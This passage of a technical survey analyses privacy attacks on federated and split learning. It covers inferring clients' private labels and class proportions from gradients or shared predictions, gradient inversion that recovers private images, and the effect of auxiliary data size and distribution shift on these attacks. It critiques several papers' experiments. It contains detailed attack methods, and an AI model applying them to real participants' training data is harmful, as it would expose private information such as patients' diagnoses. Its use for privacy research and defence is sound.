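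$$r \cdot r' = p \cdot p' - p_{c'} - p'_{c} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c = c' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The extra 1 makes gradients from the same class more alike. If an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) is 1 for two examples of the same class and −0.11 for two of different classes. With only two classes, $r$ and $r'$ always point in the same or opposite directions, however well the model is trained.

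The attacker sees these vectors only after the top model's weights have transformed them. Liu and Lyu treat the cosine similarity as unchanged, but the weights can change the angles between the vectors. With two classes and a single-layer top model, however, the separation remains exact because the weights map opposite vectors to opposite vectors.

To find the groups, the attacker scales every gradient to length 1 and applies K-means clustering. The algorithm places one centre at the gradient of a labelled example from each class, then repeatedly assigns the other gradients to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its group. The attack needs one labelled example per class, mainly to show which group belongs to which class. If one class is much rarer than the other, as in fraud detection, the attacker can match groups to classes by size, without any labels.

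When the model was split just before the last layer, Liu and Lyu recovered every training label on six datasets, including CIFAR-100. This was better than the models' own accuracy, which is possible because the label holder computes the gradient from the true label even when the model gets the example wrong. When the model was split right after the first layer, the attack still recovered 99.9% of the labels on handwritten digits, but only 75% on CIFAR-10 and 22% on CIFAR-100.

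After training, the attacker no longer receives gradients, but it can still infer labels by clustering its bottom model's outputs. When the network was split near its end, this method was 99.7% accurate on CIFAR-10's training images and 72% accurate on new images.

For tasks with two classes, the length of the gradient can be enough to infer the private labels. The survey on split learning describes an attack that uses a threshold on gradient length to separate positive examples, such as clicks on advertisements, from negative ones, because the positive examples have larger gradients.

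### Trying every assignment of labels

The Label Enumeration Attack, which *LEA* introduced in March 2026, needs no labelled examples. It uses simulated models to work out which cluster belongs to which class:

1. The attacker divides its own data into as many clusters as there are classes.
2. It lists every way of assigning the classes to the clusters.
3. For each assignment, it labels its data accordingly and trains a copy of its initial model for one round. If the real system has a top model, the attacker adds an imitation.
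4. It compares the first gradient from each copy with the one from the real training, and picks the copy with the highest cosine similarity.
5. It finishes training that copy and uses it to predict the labels.

The simulated models train on the attacker's real features with guessed labels, instead of auxiliary examples with known labels. If the clusters match the classes, the correct guess should produce a gradient close to the real one. The paper derives that the two gradients are identical, but it assumes that the attacker's predictions equal the joint model's, which ignores the other parties' contributions.

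Comparing the first gradients works better than comparing the models' parameters. In a test on breast cancer records, with logistic regression and a top model, the wrong copy's parameters had a similarity of 0.95 to the real model's, while the correct copy's had a similarity of only 0.71. For the first gradients, the similarity was 0.97 for the correct copy and −0.72 for the wrong one.

Ten classes can be assigned to ten clusters in 3,628,800 ways, and the full search trains a model for each. A faster version takes two clusters at a time and tries every pair of remaining classes for them. It trains 90 models for the first two clusters, then 56, 30, 12 and 2, for a total of 190. On handwritten digits this took about 82 minutes, compared with an estimated three years for the full search.

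The attacker held about two thirds of each digit image and clustered the images with 89% accuracy. The attack then predicted 94% of the labels correctly without a top model and 83% with one. On the breast cancer records, its accuracy was 92% to 97%.

The results on a set of credit records are less impressive. The attack scored between 81% and 94%, but one class was about ten times as common as the other, so always guessing the more common class would score about 91%.

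The attack fails if the attacker's data does not form clusters that match the classes. With only one of the ten credit features, clustering accuracy was 49% and attack accuracy 51%. When there is a top model, the attack also requires all of that model's initial weights to be positive, so that the attacker can give its imitation weights the same signs. This is a serious restriction because networks normally start with both positive and negative weights.

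*LEA* reports that its enumeration attack is 50% to 90% more accurate than the best existing attacks when no auxiliary data is available. However, the researchers ran one of those older attacks, model completion, without the labelled examples it needs, so its predictions were only guesses. When there is no top model and the system returns a separate gradient for each example, the direct attack recovers every label. The enumeration attack is therefore most useful when the system returns only batch gradients and the attacker has no labels, unless the label holder has secretly renamed the classes, a defence the paper also tests.

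### Does the bottom model learn the labels?

Model completion assumes that the bottom model learns something about the labels during joint training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*. They argue that the bottom model mainly learns to describe the features, while the top model learns to connect them to the labels. In their view, the attacks succeed because the classes in standard datasets already match natural groups in the data, such as pictures of cats, which look alike even without labels.

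Their first evidence is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The highest mutual information between any layer's outputs and the labels was 13 to 307 times as large in the top model as in the bottom model. The gap grew with the number of parties, which is consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that attacks were weaker with ten parties.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that mutual information with the labels rises from layer to layer, but this cannot be right, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output and so cannot add information about the true labels. They assume that once a layer's output is known, the original features reveal nothing more about the label. Under that assumption, the information would stay constant through the bottom model. The measurements probably show that labels become easier to read from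 later layers, which still matters to an attacker with little data.

The more direct test keeps the features but changes the labels. Liu and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five groups, such as "pets" for cats and dogs, and had a model classify handwritten digits as odd or even. They report that the attacks' accuracy dropped sharply, in some cases below random guessing.

Much of this drop comes from how they scored the attacks. A task with fewer classes is easier to guess, so they rescaled each accuracy by dividing it by the new task's guessing rate and multiplying by the original one. For odd and even digits, this divides the accuracy by five, so even a perfect attack would score only 20%. Reversing the calculation for model completion gives:

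| Task | Guessing | Reported score | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ten classes | 10% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| Digits, odd or even | 50% | 18.7% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 10% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-10, five groups | 20% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

The attack on digits was almost as accurate as before. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose from 22% to 34% of the way between guessing and a perfect score. Clustering the bottom model's outputs also still separated odd from even digits with about 85% accuracy. Images of odd and even digits do not naturally form two groups, so the bottom model had probably learned something about the labels after all.

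Some of the failures are real. On photographs of house numbers, clustering scored 20.5% on the original task but 9.6% on the most altered one, where guessing would score 10% on the same scale. Liu and colleagues' warning therefore holds for some datasets and attacks, but their results do not show that these attacks' success is generally an illusion.

They also tested attacks that classify the gradients from the cut layer, and found very low accuracy even on digits with a single attacker. This conflicts with Liu and Lyu's near-perfect results on the same dataset. The algebra supports Liu and Lyu's results when the top model is a single layer, but it is less clear why their attack also worked on digits when the top model contained nearly the whole network.

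Liu and colleagues propose moving the cut layer towards the input, so that the label holder keeps more of the network. These results do not depend on the rescaling, because the task stays the same. Moving the cut by three layers had the following effect:

| Dataset | Model completion | Clustering outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96% → 94% | 95% → 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43% → 29% | 38% → 19% |
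| CINIC-10 | 53% → 26% | 44% → 14% |
| House numbers | 84% → 65% | 73% → 21% |

The joint model's accuracy barely changed, but the protection varied widely, and model completion remained far better than guessing on digits and house numbers. Moving the cut also exposes more about the features, because a shorter bottom model alters them less before sending them on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and advise against moving the cut too far.

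### When clients share only predictions

*Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* studies a form of federated distillation in which each client trains a model on its private data, runs it on public examples chosen by the server, and sends back the outputs. The server combines the outputs from all clients, and each client then trains its model to match the result.

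The public examples serve as auxiliary data, but the server needs no shadow model because the client itself runs the real model on them. The server picks a set $D$ with equal numbers from each class and estimates the client's share of class $j$ as the average predicted probability:

$$\hat p_j = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{softmax}(z(x))_j .$$

This is the average of column $j$ in the client's average-prediction table. The earlier test on a skewed part of CIFAR-10 shows why it works. The model had seen many cats and trucks, and for horse images its highest average probabilities after "horse" were 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck".

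The attack therefore depends on the model's mistakes. Suppose 80% of a hospital's scans show pneumonia, and its model gives pneumonia an average probability of 0.95 on public pneumonia scans and 0.45 on healthy ones. The server would estimate a share of 70%. If the model improved to 0.98 and 0.06, the estimate would fall to 52%, even though the hospital's data had not changed. A perfect model would always produce an estimate of 50%.

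In the experiments, ten clients trained on CIFAR-10 images, with public examples from either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The table gives the average error per class, in percentage points, for DS-FL, a distillation method. The last column is a calculated baseline that assumes $\alpha$ applies to each class.

| Client skew | Public CIFAR-10 | Public CIFAR-100 | Random label mix | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
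| $\alpha = 10$ (mild) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ (strong) | 3 | 3 | 15 | 14 |

The leak is much more serious for clients with strongly skewed data than for those with nearly even data. For the skewed clients, an error of three points per class means that the estimate puts about 15% of the examples in the wrong class, compared with about 70% for a guess of equal shares. These clients' own models were right on only 23% of test images, so their predictions mostly reflected the few classes they had learned. The paper compares the attack with random label mixes and concludes that it works best on clients with nearly even data. Its errors are smallest for those clients, but guessing equal shares does almost as well.

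This also helps explain why CIFAR-100 worked nearly as well, even though its classes differ from the clients'. The attack can use images from other classes as long as the model tends to assign them to the classes it saw most often in training. Other attacks need auxiliary examples that show how the model responds to each private class.

More training on private data made the leak worse. When clients increased their local training from two passes to six, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and estimated proportions fell from 0.15 to 0.09. The server needs only the final model's predictions, which reflect the private data more strongly after longer training, whereas attacks on FedAvg updates usually lose accuracy with more local steps. The server can also use those predictions to train an imitation of the client's model, and the paper uses this imitation to test whether particular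 examples were in the client's training data.

FedMD, another distillation method, gave some protection by training clients on the labelled public set before their private data. For clients with strongly skewed shopping records, the attack's average error per class was 10 percentage points under FedMD and 3 under DS-FL. With CIFAR-100 as the public set for CIFAR-10 clients, the two methods leaked about equally, probably because training on such different images did little to offset the skew in the private data.

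## The size and label mix of the auxiliary data

Most label inference attacks use a small, balanced auxiliary set, often with 100 examples per class or fewer. A handful per class can be enough while the shared model is poorly trained, but the attacker needs far more once the model is well trained. If the auxiliary and private label mixes differ, the estimate also depends on how the attacker averages the predictions.

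### Sampling error and bias

An attacker who estimates the model's average prediction from auxiliary data can be wrong for two reasons. Sampling error arises because a small set of examples may by chance be unusually easy or hard for the model. Bias comes from differences between the auxiliary and private data, and would remain even with unlimited examples.

The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ independent examples, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the individual predictions. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. Predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so if their average is 0.1, $\sigma$ is at most $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.3$. The standard error is then at most 0.134 with five examples and 0.03 with 100.

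A model reaches this maximum only if it gives every example a probability of 0 or 1. An untrained model with ten classes usually gives every example a probability close to 0.1. If its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error with five examples is only 0.009.

The private batch is also a limited sample, and the attacker cannot enlarge it. If both sets have the same label mix and the batch has $B$ examples, the typical difference between their average predictions is

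$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{B} + \frac{1}{m}} .$$

For a batch of 64 and $\sigma = 0.3$, this is 0.057 with 50 auxiliary examples and 0.039 with 1,000. Unlimited examples would only reduce it to 0.0375, so an auxiliary set much larger than the private batch brings little further benefit.

The sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis is a case of bias, because its private drawings were unusually hard. The server already had 96 public drawings per class, and adding more would only have given a more precise measurement of the model's response to typical drawings.

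### How many examples are enough

Chen and Vikalo tested RLU, which estimates a full average-prediction table, with 5, 10, 50 and 100 auxiliary examples per class. Clients trained on ten batches before sending an update. With five examples per class, RLU was almost as accurate as with 100 on the house-number dataset and Tiny-ImageNet. The largest drops in accuracy were 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100.

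This loss is surprisingly small, because RLU also uses the auxiliary data to estimate how the model's output scores vary together within each class, and five examples are far too few to estimate this for the 100 scores of a CIFAR-100 model. The attack probably depends mainly on the average scores, which are easier to estimate.

Dai and colleagues varied the auxiliary set for Decaf from 2 to 30 images per class on Fashion-MNIST. The distances between the true and estimated proportions, averaged over all clients and the first ten rounds, barely changed. They conclude that two images per class are enough.

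More auxiliary images did not help, but Decaf had other errors that more images could not remove. In the main experiment, with 100 images per class, one Fashion-MNIST client had seven of the ten classes. Decaf's estimate for this client had an L1 distance of 0.46 from the true shares, compared with 0.51 for guessing equal shares for the seven classes. Decaf tends to pull its estimates towards equal shares, which can hide any benefit from a larger auxiliary set.

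*GDBR* uses 1,000 auxiliary examples, or 100 per class on CIFAR-10 but only one per class on ImageNet. Its score on randomly drawn batches was still highest on ImageNet. The attack needs only one average over all the examples, and an untrained model with 1,000 classes gives each class a probability of about 0.001. For a batch of 64, an error below 0.008 in the mean prediction does not change the rounded count, so the attacker hardly needs to measure the predictions.

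In another test, the server replaced the auxiliary images with random noise. GDBR's score fell by three to six percentage points on three datasets and rose by one or two on the others. If noise works nearly as well as real images, a test on an untrained model cannot show how many real images an attacker would need later in training.

Some researchers use similar estimates to improve training rather than attack it. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (2020) describes a monitor that detects when the training data has become unbalanced. The monitor used 32 auxiliary examples, and the paper argues that one per class is enough in theory. That would be true if the model responded to every member of a class in the same way. Otherwise, an unusual example could distort the result.

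Estimating label proportions may also take less auxiliary data than reconstructing the private inputs. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this pattern in single runs of an attack on reinforcement learning agents. Estimates of how often an agent took each action stayed accurate with the smallest auxiliary set, while the reconstructed images improved with more data.

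Attacks that train simulated clients can need far more examples, because each simulated client should have about as much data as the real one. Ma and colleagues gave each simulated client thousands of examples. A server with less data can reuse examples across simulated clients, as *Fed-Listing* allows. Reuse gives the attack model more label mixes to learn from, but no new information about how examples vary within a class.

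### Pooled and class-by-class estimates

Under label shift, how the attacker averages matters more than the number of examples. *GDBR* makes a pooled estimate, using one average prediction over the whole auxiliary set. RLU instead measures the model's response to each class separately, then solves for the label mix that fits the update.

*Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning* (2019) is an early example of measuring classes separately. The attacker trains the current shared model on one label at a time and records an update for each, then uses these updates to infer which classes appear in a round, how many clients hold a given class, and the proportions of all the labels.

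Suppose 70% of a hospital's scans show pneumonia, compared with half of the server's auxiliary scans. Within each class, the hospital's scans look like the server's, and the hospital, which is the client, takes one training step. On both healthy and pneumonia scans, the model gives the wrong class an average probability of $e$. The table shows what the server would calculate with a weak model and a well-trained one, ignoring sampling error.

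| | $e = 0.40$ | $e = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pneumonia prediction on private scans | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bias gradient for pneumonia | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Mean pneumonia prediction on auxiliary scans | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pooled estimate of the pneumonia share | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Class-by-class estimate | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The pooled estimate is the auxiliary mean minus the gradient. If $q$ is the true share and $a$ the auxiliary share, this works out as

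$$\hat q = 2e\,q + (1 - 2e)\,a .$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the label mixes in the hospital's data and the server's auxiliary data. An untrained model gives both classes a probability of about 0.5, so $e = 0.5$ and the auxiliary mix has no effect. As the model improves, the estimate moves towards the auxiliary mix, and with a perfect model it would equal that mix.

For the class-by-class estimate, the server measures $e$ on each class and uses the formula for the gradient, $g = e(1 - 2q)$. Solving for the share gives

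$$q = \frac12 - \frac{g}{2e} ,$$

which does not contain $a$. The auxiliary mix affects only how many examples the server has for measuring each class.

The auxiliary set in this example is balanced, so a balanced set does not protect the pooled estimate. *Federated learning with class imbalance reduction* (2020) estimates clients' class ratios to choose a balanced group for training, and it assumes a small balanced auxiliary set. A server can easily create such a set by discarding examples of the more common classes, but the set will still differ from the data of any client whose classes are skewed.

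To correct the pooled estimate, the server can use its labels to reweight the auxiliary scans to match its first estimate, calculate a new average prediction, and repeat. Each round multiplies the remaining error by $1 - 2e$. With the weak model, the estimate goes from 0.66 to 0.692 and then to 0.698. With the well-trained model, it takes about 20 more rounds to come within 0.02 of the true share. Both sequences converge to the class-by-class estimate.

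### The cost of removing the bias

Class-by-class estimation removes the bias from label shift but can greatly increase the sampling error. Let $h$ be the average pneumonia probability that the server measures on healthy scans, and $r$ the average healthy probability on pneumonia scans. The estimated share is then

$$\hat q = \frac{h - g}{h + r} .$$

With the well-trained model, $h$ and $r$ are both 0.05, so the server divides by only 0.1, which magnifies small errors as in the earlier X-ray example.

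The next table gives the approximate standard error for this model in the worst case, where it is always fully confident but wrong on 5% of scans. The figures exclude chance variation in the private batch.

| Auxiliary scans per class | Standard error of the class-by-class estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 |

With only five scans per class, such a model has a 60% chance of classifying all ten correctly. The server would then measure $h$ and $r$ as zero and could not calculate a share. Real models are rarely so certain, but an attacker could easily need hundreds of examples per class against an accurate model. RLU's good results with five per class do not rule this out, because Chen and Vikalo do not say how accurate the shared model was in that test.

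A small private batch also limits the estimate's accuracy. In a batch of 64 scans, the same model would make about three mistakes, and one mistake more or fewer would change the gradient by about 0.016 and the estimated share by 0.16. No amount of auxiliary data can correct this, because it does not reveal how many mistakes the model made on the private scans.

The pooled estimate avoids this amplification. In the example, its bias of 0.18 is similar to the standard error of the class-by-class estimate with 100 scans per class, so the pooled estimate could sometimes be closer to the truth. Even then, it would reveal little about the hospital because it would mostly reflect the server's own label mix.

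### Tests with skewed clients

Chen and Vikalo varied the label mix of the private data and kept the auxiliary set balanced, as did *GDBR*. The table shows instance accuracy (%) in Chen and Vikalo's CIFAR-10 test after ten local batches.

| Client skew | RLU | LLG+ | ZLG+ | iRLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 5$ (mild) | 93.1 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 82.0 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 94.3 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 76.6 |
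| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 94.4 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 71.5 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.7 | 83.1 | 81.2 | 63.0 |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ (strong) | 96.1 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 44.9 |

RLU was the only attack that did not get worse as clients became more skewed. At $\alpha = 5$ it was slightly less accurate than LLG+ and ZLG+, although the paper describes it as consistently better than the earlier attacks.

The scores at different values of $\alpha$ are hard to compare because the difficulty of guessing changes with $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 5$, guessing that all classes are equally common would score a little over 80%, about the same as iRLG. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the same guess would score at most 30%, because clients hold only two or three classes. LLG+ and ZLG+ therefore revealed more about the skewed clients than about the balanced ones, even though they were less accurate on the skewed clients.

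RLU keeps a separate row for each class, while LLG+ averages over the other classes. The test used untrained models, which respond to every class in nearly the same way, so the auxiliary label mix should hardly matter at the first step. The table therefore doesn't prove that class-by-class estimation solves label shift. iRLG uses no auxiliary data, and its accuracy fell the most.

The ten local steps are a more likely explanation. A client with two classes quickly trains its model to favour them, and an attack that measures only the starting model misses this change, which RLU simulates. The table is good evidence that RLU can handle skewed clients early in training, but weaker evidence about how it handles label shift when the attacked model is well trained.

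*GDBR* compared five kinds of private batch: random, uniform, single-class, drawn from a subset of classes, and imbalanced. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, GDBR did best on single-class batches, scoring 94% and 99%, even though a pooled estimate should do badly on them if label shift matters, because a single-class batch is as far from a balanced auxiliary set as a batch can be. On the three ten-class datasets, it did best on imbalanced batches, scoring 90% to 97%.

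These results fit the formula for the pooled estimate. GDBR attacks a newly initialised model, for which the formula gives the auxiliary mix almost no weight. The results do not show that the same estimate would stay accurate under label shift after training, when the formula would give the auxiliary mix most of the weight.

### Skewing the auxiliary labels

A direct test of the label mix's effect would keep the private data and the model fixed and change only the class proportions in the auxiliary set. Published experiments on label inference rarely do this. The test should include a well-trained model, since the theory predicts little effect on an untrained one. It should also keep the number of examples in the rarest class constant, to separate the effect of label shift from that of having fewer examples. If one class makes up 1% of a set of 1,000, the attacker has only ten examples for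 measuring the model's response to that class.

The closest available evidence comes from *VTarbel* (2025), which studies an attack with a different goal. The attacker, in vertical federated learning, wants the trained system to give chosen inputs a particular label. The attacker selects some of the available examples as a preparation set and uses it to train a surrogate that imitates the joint model. The attacker also trains an imitation of the detector that the defender uses to catch manipulated inputs.

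The test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The attack succeeded 92% of the time on both networks tested when the target class was one-eighth as common as the other, compared with 93% to 94% when the classes were equally common. The attacker clustered the images before choosing them to keep the preparation set balanced. When the attacker instead chose images at random, the success rate was near zero for imbalances worse than one to five.

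A skewed set can therefore make an attack that trains an imitation model fail, and rebalancing the set can make the attack work again. The comparison with label inference is loose, because this attack aims to force a label rather than estimate a proportion. An attacker with labelled auxiliary data could also rebalance it more easily, by counting the examples in each class instead of clustering them.

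### Missing classes

Rebalancing is impossible if the auxiliary set has no examples of a class, which could easily happen with a rare disease. Many attacks rely on having examples of every class. Zhou and colleagues retrain the model on such examples, and Dai and colleagues require at least a few images of each class, which they suggest a server could find in public sources, buy, or get by asking clients to upload a small amount of data to train the initial model.

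The sign rule still works without examples of the class and can give a minimum count. To estimate the full count, the attacker needs to know how the model responds to that class.

Suppose the auxiliary data for the earlier batch of eight, with label counts of 5, 2 and 1, contains equal numbers of examples from classes 1 and 2 but none from class 3. An attacker who leaves class 3 out of RLU's equations gets 5.7 and 2.3, which round to 6 and 2, so the class 3 example is counted as class 1. A pooled estimate, though cruder, gives 4.8, 2.2 and 1.0, which round to the correct counts. It does better because this weak model gives class 3 an average probability of 0.25 even on examples of the other two classes, the same as on the private batch.

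With a well-trained model, the pooled estimate would be far too low for the missing class. Suppose the model has ten classes and gives the correct one an average probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The auxiliary mix then receives a weight of $0.91 - 0.01 = 0.9$. Because the missing class's auxiliary share is zero, its estimated share is only a tenth of its true share. A disease that makes up 30% of a client's scans would be estimated at 3%.

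If the auxiliary data lacks a class, attackers might assume that the model responds to it roughly as it does to the others. This would be reasonable for an untrained model, but less so later in training, when the model may perform unusually badly on a class that is rare in public data.

A different problem arises if the client lacks a class that the auxiliary data contains. Decaf normally removes such classes before it estimates proportions. When Dai and colleagues skipped this step on handwritten digits, the distances were several times larger for the six clients with missing classes, while the results for the four clients with all ten classes did not change. The distances grew partly because Decaf's even mixture then gives a share to classes that the client does not have.

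### Simulated clients with unsuitable label mixes

An attack that learns from simulated clients needs examples of every class and a suitable range of label mixes. If the simulated clients all have nearly balanced data, a network trained on them could achieve a low error by predicting equal class shares for every client, without learning what a heavily skewed client's update looks like.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the share of dogs among the simulated clients follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of $\tau$. The update reveals the share with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is $s$. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is then

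$$10\% + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(x - 10\%) ,$$

where $x$ is the share that the update suggests. For a real client with 40% dogs, $x$ is 40% on average. If $\tau$ and $s$ are both five percentage points, the average prediction is only 25%. If the simulated clients vary more, with $\tau$ at 15 points, it rises to 37%. As with the pooled estimate, the attacker's own choice of data pulls the answer away from the truth, and more simulated clients of the same kind would not help.

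Ma and colleagues reduce this risk by simulating three kinds of client. Some have nearly equal numbers from every class, some have only a few classes (three for images, two for news articles), and some draw their class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution. These clients cover many label mixes, but one with six equally common classes and none of the other four would be rare among them. The test clients followed the same three designs, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on a client unlike any of them. A simple way to check would be to leave one design out of training and use it only for testing.

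*Fed-Listing* gives some evidence that the attack depends on how well the simulated clients cover the possible label mixes. The server divides its auxiliary data into subsets with roughly equal class proportions, then splits each subset among simulated clients in one of four ways: equal proportions, random proportions, one class per client, or some classes missing. For clients with random proportions, the attack improved as the server ran more simulated training sessions. For clients with one class or with missing classes, it improved when more of the simulated clients had the same kind of mix.

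A real server would not know which kind of client it faced, so it could not choose the best collection for each victim. It could first use the sign rule to see which classes the client probably has, then simulate clients with only those classes. These simulated clients would be closer to the victim, provided the sign rule had not missed any classes.

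## Auxiliary data whose features differ from the private data

Under feature shift, examples of the same class look different in the auxiliary and private data, so the model may respond to them differently. An attacker can correct for label shift by measuring each class separately, but this does not correct for feature shift because the auxiliary examples within each class still differ from the private ones. Researchers have rarely tested how feature shift affects label inference. Most of the evidence comes from attacks that recover private images or text, copy a client's model, or identify training examples.

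### Why more auxiliary data does not help

Row $n$ of the average-prediction table $S$ is an average over the examples of class $n$:

$$S_{n,j} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid n)}\,[\,p_j(x)\,] .$$

Label shift leaves $p(x \mid n)$ unchanged, so each row approaches its correct values as the attacker adds examples. Feature shift changes $p(x \mid n)$, so the rows approach the values for the attacker's own images instead, and adding more examples does not correct the error.

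In the previous section's hospital example, 70% of scans show pneumonia. The model gives healthy scans an average pneumonia probability of $h$ and pneumonia scans an average healthy probability of $r$. Suppose pneumonia is slightly easier to see in the server's public scans than in the hospital's, so the server's estimate of $r$ is 0.02 too low. Its estimate of $h$ is correct, and it has enough scans to make sampling error negligible.

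| | Weak model | Well-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| True $h$ and $r$ | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Bias gradient for pneumonia | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| $r$ measured on the public scans | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Estimated pneumonia share | 0.718 | 0.875 |

For the well-trained model, the estimate is $(0.05 + 0.02)/(0.05 + 0.03) = 0.875$. With 10,000 public scans per class, the standard error would be at most about 0.02, so the server could have a precise estimate that is still wrong by 0.175.

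### Why the error grows as the model improves

Let $\delta_h$ and $\delta_r$ be the amounts by which the auxiliary data overstates $h$ and $r$, and let $q$ be the true share. Substituting the measured values $\hat h$ and $\hat r$ into the class-by-class formula gives

$$\hat q - q = \frac{(1-q)\,\delta_h - q\,\delta_r}{\hat h + \hat r} .$$

The numerator is the error in the mean pneumonia prediction for the hospital's true mix of scans, and it is 0.014 for both models. The denominator falls from 0.78 to 0.08, so the same prediction error makes the error in the estimate almost ten times as large.

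The same happens with more classes. If $\hat S$ is the measured table and $\Delta$ its error, an exact solution of the equations satisfies

$$(I - \hat S^\top)(\hat q - q) = \Delta^\top q .$$

An accurate model's table is close to the identity matrix $I$, so $I - \hat S^\top$ is close to zero and a small $\Delta$ can produce a large error in the proportions. RLU keeps the proportions between 0 and 1, which limits the error but does not remove it.

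This assumes that the gap between the two datasets stays the same size as the model improves. If the gap shrank in proportion to the model's errors, the estimate would not get worse. For example, if $h$ and $r$ were always 1.5 times as high on the public scans, the estimate would be 0.633 for both models.

The gap could also widen, because the model learns from the clients' data, not the server's. Suppose the hospital treats children and the public scans are of adults. The well-trained model still has $h = r = 0.05$ on the hospital's scans, but it misses more pneumonia on the public ones, and the server measures $r$ as 0.25. The server then estimates the share as $0.07/0.30$, or 23%, when the true share is 70%.

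A pooled estimate from a balanced set is much less sensitive to this mistake. In the table's example, the 0.02 error would raise the estimate only from 0.66 to 0.67 for the weak model and from 0.52 to 0.53 for the well-trained one, although 0.53 is still far below the true 0.70.

### Recovering labels with dummy images

Dummy images, which have no meaningful content, are an extreme case of feature shift. Wainakh and colleagues tested their attack with dummy images instead of real ones, using the type that worked best on each dataset: black images for handwritten digits and celebrity photographs, random pixels for house numbers, and white images for CIFAR-100. An attacker with no real examples would have no obvious way to make that choice, so the results probably overstate how well the attack would work with dummy images in practice.

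On untrained models and single-batch updates, the attack's success rate with dummy images dropped noticeably on CIFAR-100, which Wainakh and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the pictures. The variant that uses only the gradients stayed above 96% on the same dataset, so the attack worked better without auxiliary data than with unsuitable data.

Real images sometimes did worse than dummy images. In the test that followed FedAvg training on handwritten digits, where clients took several steps per update, the success rate with dummy images fell from 80% to nearly 70%, while the rate with real images fell to nearly 60%. Guessing succeeded about 40% of the time.

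For GDBR, random noise worked nearly as well as real images on convolutional networks, but it was much worse on a small vision transformer. Averaged over four batch sizes, *GDBR* reports these scores:

| Private data | Real auxiliary images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 64% | 46% |
| House numbers | 66% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64% | 36% |

The transformer was newly initialised, so errors in its predictions should have mattered little. But GDBR also uses the auxiliary data to estimate the outputs of a hidden layer, and noise probably made those estimates poor. Feature shift can therefore harm an attack on an untrained model if the attack uses auxiliary data to estimate more than the predictions. The table shows how much real images help more clearly than it shows the size of the leak, because if the batches came at random from all ten classes, guessing that the labels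 were evenly spread would score about 74% on batches of 64.

Real but mismatched examples gave mixed results in two tests described earlier. Typical public sketches worked poorly when the private sketches were unusually hard. In federated distillation, CIFAR-100 images worked almost as well as CIFAR-10 images against CIFAR-10 clients.

### Recovering images and text from gradients

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, train a neural network to turn gradients back into the private inputs. The server is honest-but-curious. It runs auxiliary examples through the shared model, computes their gradients and applies whatever defence the clients use. It then trains the network $f_\theta$ to recover each example from its defended gradient. For a single image, the network minimises

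$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{auxiliary data}}\;\bigl\lVert f_\theta\bigl(D(\nabla \ell(x,y))\bigr) - x \bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

where $D$ is the defence and $\nabla \ell(x,y)$ the gradient. For a batch, the loss uses whichever order of the images gives the best match. Large models have too many parameters to feed in directly, so the server randomly assigns the gradient's entries to a smaller number of bins and adds up each bin.

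In the main image test, the private images came from the CIFAR-10 test set and the server had all 50,000 training images. The next table gives the mean squared pixel error (lower is better) for single images on a small network. The first two rows show older attacks that search for an image with a matching gradient. The last row, explained below, uses auxiliary images from other classes.

| Attack | No defence | Only signs sent | 99% pruned | Noise added |
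|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| Search with an image generator | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.043 | 0.124 |
| Learned inversion | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Learned inversion, other classes | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.029 |

The defences worked fairly well against the search attacks but much less well against a network trained on defended gradients. The network did almost as well with 5,000 auxiliary images as with 50,000, and with 500 it still beat both search attacks whenever the client used a defence.

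Wu and colleagues tested mismatched data by splitting CIFAR-10 into two sets of five classes and training the shared model on one set. A fraction $\beta$ of the auxiliary images came from the private classes and the rest from the other five. At $\beta = 0.01$, the server had only 250 images from the private classes but still beat the search attacks against every defence. When only signs were sent, its error was at most 0.02.

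At $\beta = 0$ the error was very high, possibly because the network had seen neither images of the private classes nor gradients produced by their labels.

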